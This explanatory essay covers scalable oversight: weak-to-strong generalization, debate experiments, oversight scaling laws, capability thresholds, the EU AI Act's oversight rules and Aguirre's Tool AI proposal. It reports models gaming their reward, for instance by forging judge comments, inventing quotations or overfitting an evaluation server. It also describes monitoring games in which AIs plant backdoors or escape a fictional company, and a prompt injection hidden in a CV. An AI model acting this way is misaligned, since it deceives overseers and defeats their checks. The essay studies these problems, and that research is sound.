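The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

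$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is $(72-60)/(80-60) = 0.6$. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. The PGR does not show the size of the gap, since a student at 61.2% with a ceiling of 62% would also get 0.6.

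The student can beat its supervisor because pretraining may already have given it the right concept, so the labels only have to show which concept to use. The student may still learn the supervisor's consistent mistakes, like those of the engineer who always overlooked one kind of memory bug. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations: the student has more capacity than its supervisor, it faces a stronger penalty for fitting the labels too closely, or its training stops before it learns the mistakes.

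The results varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

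The last task is the most worrying, because developers use such predictions to train chat assistants.

Burns and colleagues raised some of these figures with two methods, though neither worked everywhere. On the language questions, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped.

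A wider gap between supervisor and student lowers PGR on some tasks but not others. PGR rose with student size on the language questions but fell in chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that it also fell steadily on an image-recognition test as the supervisor got weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limits mainly to the supervisor, which has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and to training the student too long on the supervisor's labels.

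Burns and colleagues gained about 5 points of PGR in predicting preferred replies, and 15 on the language questions, by stopping the student's training at the best moment. But they found that moment by checking the student against correct answers, which an overseer wouldn't have when deciding when to stop in practice.

They also warn that their experiments may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably represent human judgement very well, which makes it easier for training to produce an evaluation simulator. The students' training data also included a great deal of human text about these kinds of tasks, so the right answers may have been easy to bring out. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to reach.

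AI systems have since worked on the problem themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 with a pair of small models. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents had access to an evaluation server, and the gains vanished in production. A person supervising a more capable system has no such server to check answers against. Anthropic writes that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't simply overfit.

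### Two advisers who disagree

Another approach is to help the supervisor judge the system's answers. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks a winner. The judge may be unable to solve the problem but still able to follow an objection to a wrong solution. If one system claims that the diamond in the vault is safe, its opponent might point out a shadow that falls the wrong way. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

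Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. In a comparison group, people questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong.

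Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 of 92 people. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would have improved even if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. After the debates, it scored about 9 points higher than the group with a single adviser, but a difference of that size between groups of 92 and 80 could be due to chance.

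When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate, 75% were right, but these were only about a quarter of all judgements.

The results for AI judges were much less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that played the part of particular people reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

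### When a critic helps

This inconsistency may arise partly because some judges check what they read and others don't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used coding problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic argued for or against it depending on what the critic concluded, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

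Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, where the judge endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In training, endorsing a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge worked through the critic's claims itself. Neither was true of the other two pairs. In one of them, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when it had no critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had written.

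Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding suggests that developers should compare the critic with the judge on problems with known answers before relying on debate. They would still have to assume that the result carries over to problems whose answers they don't know. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided almost all the benefit with less computation.

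### As the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and a system trying to defeat it:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among the players.
- **Debate.** A judge tries to pick the right side.
- **Backdoor code.** An auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program.
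- **Wargames.** A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' replies. If one model is rated 400 points above another there, people should choose its reply about 91% of the time.

They then considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is a product:

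$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If each of five stages has a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. But a single large step can be even riskier, so the best number of stages depends on the game.

With the best number of stages, the estimated chance of overseeing a system 400 points stronger was as follows:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
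| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate is not directly comparable with the others, which are far lower, because a judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

The details are more encouraging for debate, because stronger judges chose the right side more often and stronger debaters were no better at beating the judge. Better judges could therefore help even against very persuasive systems. In backdoor code, the attackers improved faster than the auditors. Stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

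These figures come from lines fitted to games between existing models, not from a real attempt to control a much stronger system. The opponents were also deceiving because they were told to, and pretending to escape from an imaginary company is quite different from escaping from a real one.

A very weak judge may do better with advisers who cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This method depends on the advisers not reaching the same wrong answer, which is a serious weakness if both are copies of one model.

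### Training against a judge

A judge that works well in a single test may fail once a model is trained to get its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition maths problems using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to write comments as if they came from the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

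In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic. If the judge accepted a solution in six of eight readings, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge continued to tell right solutions from wrong ones about as well for much longer, and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
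| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only about 2 points. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. When nobody knows the answers, developers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate if they stop late is much safer.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict and had to answer in under 50 words. The model learned to fool it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the normal judge. (Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from extra rounds, but they didn't train their models on the verdicts.)

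Critics can learn to fool the judge too. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to at most 150 words prevented this but also made subtle mistakes harder to explain. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and made claims in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, training by debate would normally produce a model that fools the judge.

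In their experiment, the model learned to fool the judge even faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side. Such comparisons can therefore be unreliable as a reward for training a model, but they can still be reliable for measuring a finished one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that AI judges from before the introduction of reasoning models underestimated those models, and that most methods became less accurate as the gap in capability grew. Comparing models in pairs was the exception.

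### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe

Companies that release powerful models often set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a threshold for cybersecurity called Critical. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The level below, High, requires safeguards before release, while Critical also requires them during development.

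A successful attack in a test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it hasn't, so a developer needs a rule for uncertain cases. The developer can treat the model as below the threshold until someone shows it is dangerous, or as above the threshold until someone shows it is safe.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would detect the ability 70% of the time if it were there. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

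$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 7\%$$

Under the first rule, the company can release the model. Under the second, it can't, unless it considers 7% low enough.

OpenAI applied something close to the second rule to GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused whatever internal work with the model didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

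The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence rather than the model itself. In August, OpenAI adopted stricter controls, despite their drawbacks, before it had reached a firm conclusion. Its later designation changed the conditions for a release but did not prevent one. The safety of a release then depends largely on whether the refusals and access limits work, and those need testing too.

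The main argument for this approach is that a company that has to show its model is safe has a reason to test it thoroughly. If the company can release the model unless someone shows it to be dangerous, it benefits from weak tests, because they find fewer problems. Precaution also makes sense when the possible harm is permanent, since a company can release a delayed model later but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

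### The cost of precaution

In the example, 93 of every 100 models that passed the test would be harmless, and a company that held them all back would delay 93 harmless models to stop seven dangerous ones. If delay prevents the harm completely, it is worthwhile when

$$p \times \text{harm} > \text{cost of delay}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous. At 7%, the harm would have to be more than about 14 times the cost of delay. A cyberattack on a hospital network might well be that serious, but a few embarrassing answers wouldn't be.

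Delay does harm beyond lost profit. When a company restricts a model that finds software flaws, the people who repair those flaws lose its help. A careful company that delays may also lose customers to a less careful one. Tests can also make a system look more useful than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often seem to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A model that looks dangerous in a test may still fail at a real attack.

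Tests can't completely rule out that a model has a particular ability, so a company that required proof of this before release would never release anything. A workable rule therefore has to set an acceptable level of risk, which is a judgement about other people's safety as well as a technical one. It also has to take safeguards into account, because a company that can't show that a model is unable to plan an attack might still be able to show that its customers can't get such a plan from it.

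### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts some of these judgements into law. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" regardless of how its maker puts it on the market, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

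"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computation as an indication. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A common estimate of the computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about $10^{23}$ operations.

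The figure is only an indication. The guidelines give the example of a model that used $10^{24}$ operations but can only transcribe speech. It isn't general-purpose, because it competently performs only a narrow set of tasks.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. A model with 100 billion weights trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would reach this level. Its maker must then evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The maker can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

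The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its ability. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and the total doesn't indicate what the model has learned. But the model can't lower this measure by deliberately performing badly, as it can with a test score.

### Can overseers understand the system?

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess whether people can repay a loan. Whether these rules apply depends on how people use a system, so they can cover narrow programs as well as general ones. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it.

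Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 refers only to understanding a system's "relevant" capacities, and it calls for measures that are appropriate and proportionate. Nobody could comply if "understand" meant knowing everything a system knows or being able to foresee each decision, but an employer could reasonably be expected to know how accurate a hiring program was in tests, which applicants it judges badly, and what kinds of application the tests left out.

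This is feasible for a narrow program that takes a fixed form and returns a score. It is much harder with a general language model that reads free text, because applicants can write anything. An applicant might hide an instruction to the model in a CV, and no table of error rates would cover every such trick. The employer can make the task easier by restricting what the model receives and what it may return.

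An overseer who can override a program's decisions can make them less accurate. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. If its overseer reverses 30% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, she corrects 30 mistakes and makes 90 new ones, so accuracy drops from 90% to 84%. Such an overseer is quite plausible, since participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

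An overseer needs some information that the program lacks, such as an interview with the applicant or a second opinion, and the time to use it. An employer that gives one person 500 decisions to approve each day may have formally appointed an overseer without getting any real oversight. The article's demand can therefore be met in a limited sense for well-defined uses, but only if somebody measures whether the overseer's interventions improve the results.

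### The case against combining three properties

Some people think it would be better not to build systems that are so hard to oversee. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He points out that this combination makes people so effective, and that a system that matched the best humans in all three could replace people entirely.

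Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which has at most two of the three properties at a high level. This is less strict than allowing only narrow systems. A superhuman program for predicting protein structures would qualify because it is narrow. A broad assistant that does nothing without a person's approval could also qualify because it isn't autonomous. He thinks developers could combine such tools into larger systems that people still control.

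He proposes hard limits on the computation that companies may use to train and run AI. He believes governments could enforce these limits through the specialised chips, because few companies make them. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. More limited systems would be exempt from strict liability, which would give companies a financial reason to build them.

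Part of his case is that nobody can control what they can neither understand nor predict. That is too strong as a general claim, since nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves and it was no danger to anyone. A better argument for narrow systems is that an observer can list what such a system can do and check the results.

### Narrow systems can be opaque too

A narrow system can still be hard to understand, as Stockfish's neural network is, and can still have hidden weaknesses, like the one that let an amateur beat KataGo.

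A narrow system can also do great harm if its one task is dangerous, such as designing toxic molecules or finding flaws in banking software. An observer can describe either task in a sentence, but that doesn't make the system safe to release. Aguirre's proposal partly allows for this, since he wants regulation to become stricter as risk increases, but that means regulators must assess more than generality.

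Compute limits would restrict a very large model that can only forecast the weather, and they might miss a smaller system that acts on its own and is good at hacking. Regulators would also have to lower the limits whenever better methods reduced the computation needed for a given ability.

### Assembling a general system from narrow parts

People can also assemble a general system from narrow ones. A planner that can call any of 20 programs, each of which does one thing, such as searching the web, writing an email, transferring money or editing a file, has $20^5$, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five calls. Evaluators could find each program harmless and still not know what the combination might do. For example, an email program and a payment program are ordinary office software, but together they can carry out a fraud.

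Aguirre's distinction is useful here because the planner supplies the autonomy. A rule that a person must approve each payment would restrict the whole assembly, whatever its parts. Such rules have to apply to the system people use, not just to each component. They are also hard to keep, because a company that removes the approval step works faster, and competition will push others to do the same.

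### What a ban would give up

General systems can do things that a collection of narrow ones can't do easily. Someone who receives a letter about a disputed hospital bill may need it translated, checked against an insurance policy and answered politely. Nobody is likely to build a separate program for that combination. Breadth can also improve individual skills, as when Zhao and colleagues' model got better at maths by training on code.

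Oversight increasingly relies on general systems, such as the language models used as critics in debate and as activation oracles. An observer limited to narrow tools would lose some of the most flexible ways to examine an opaque system, even a narrow one.

These benefits come mainly from generality and intelligence, so they are a stronger argument against a ban on general systems than against Aguirre's proposal. He would give up autonomy in the broadest and most capable systems, and the resulting loss is harder to estimate. An assistant that waits for approval at every step is much less useful for a task with thousands of steps, such as a long series of experiments. A person who approves thousands of steps without being able to judge them also exercises little control.

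Companies could instead require approval only for steps that can't be undone, such as publishing data, sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. The system would keep most of its speed, and the overseer would need to understand a few consequences instead of everything the system knows. This works only if the list of such steps is complete, and a system that knows more than its overseer may find an irreversible step that she left out.
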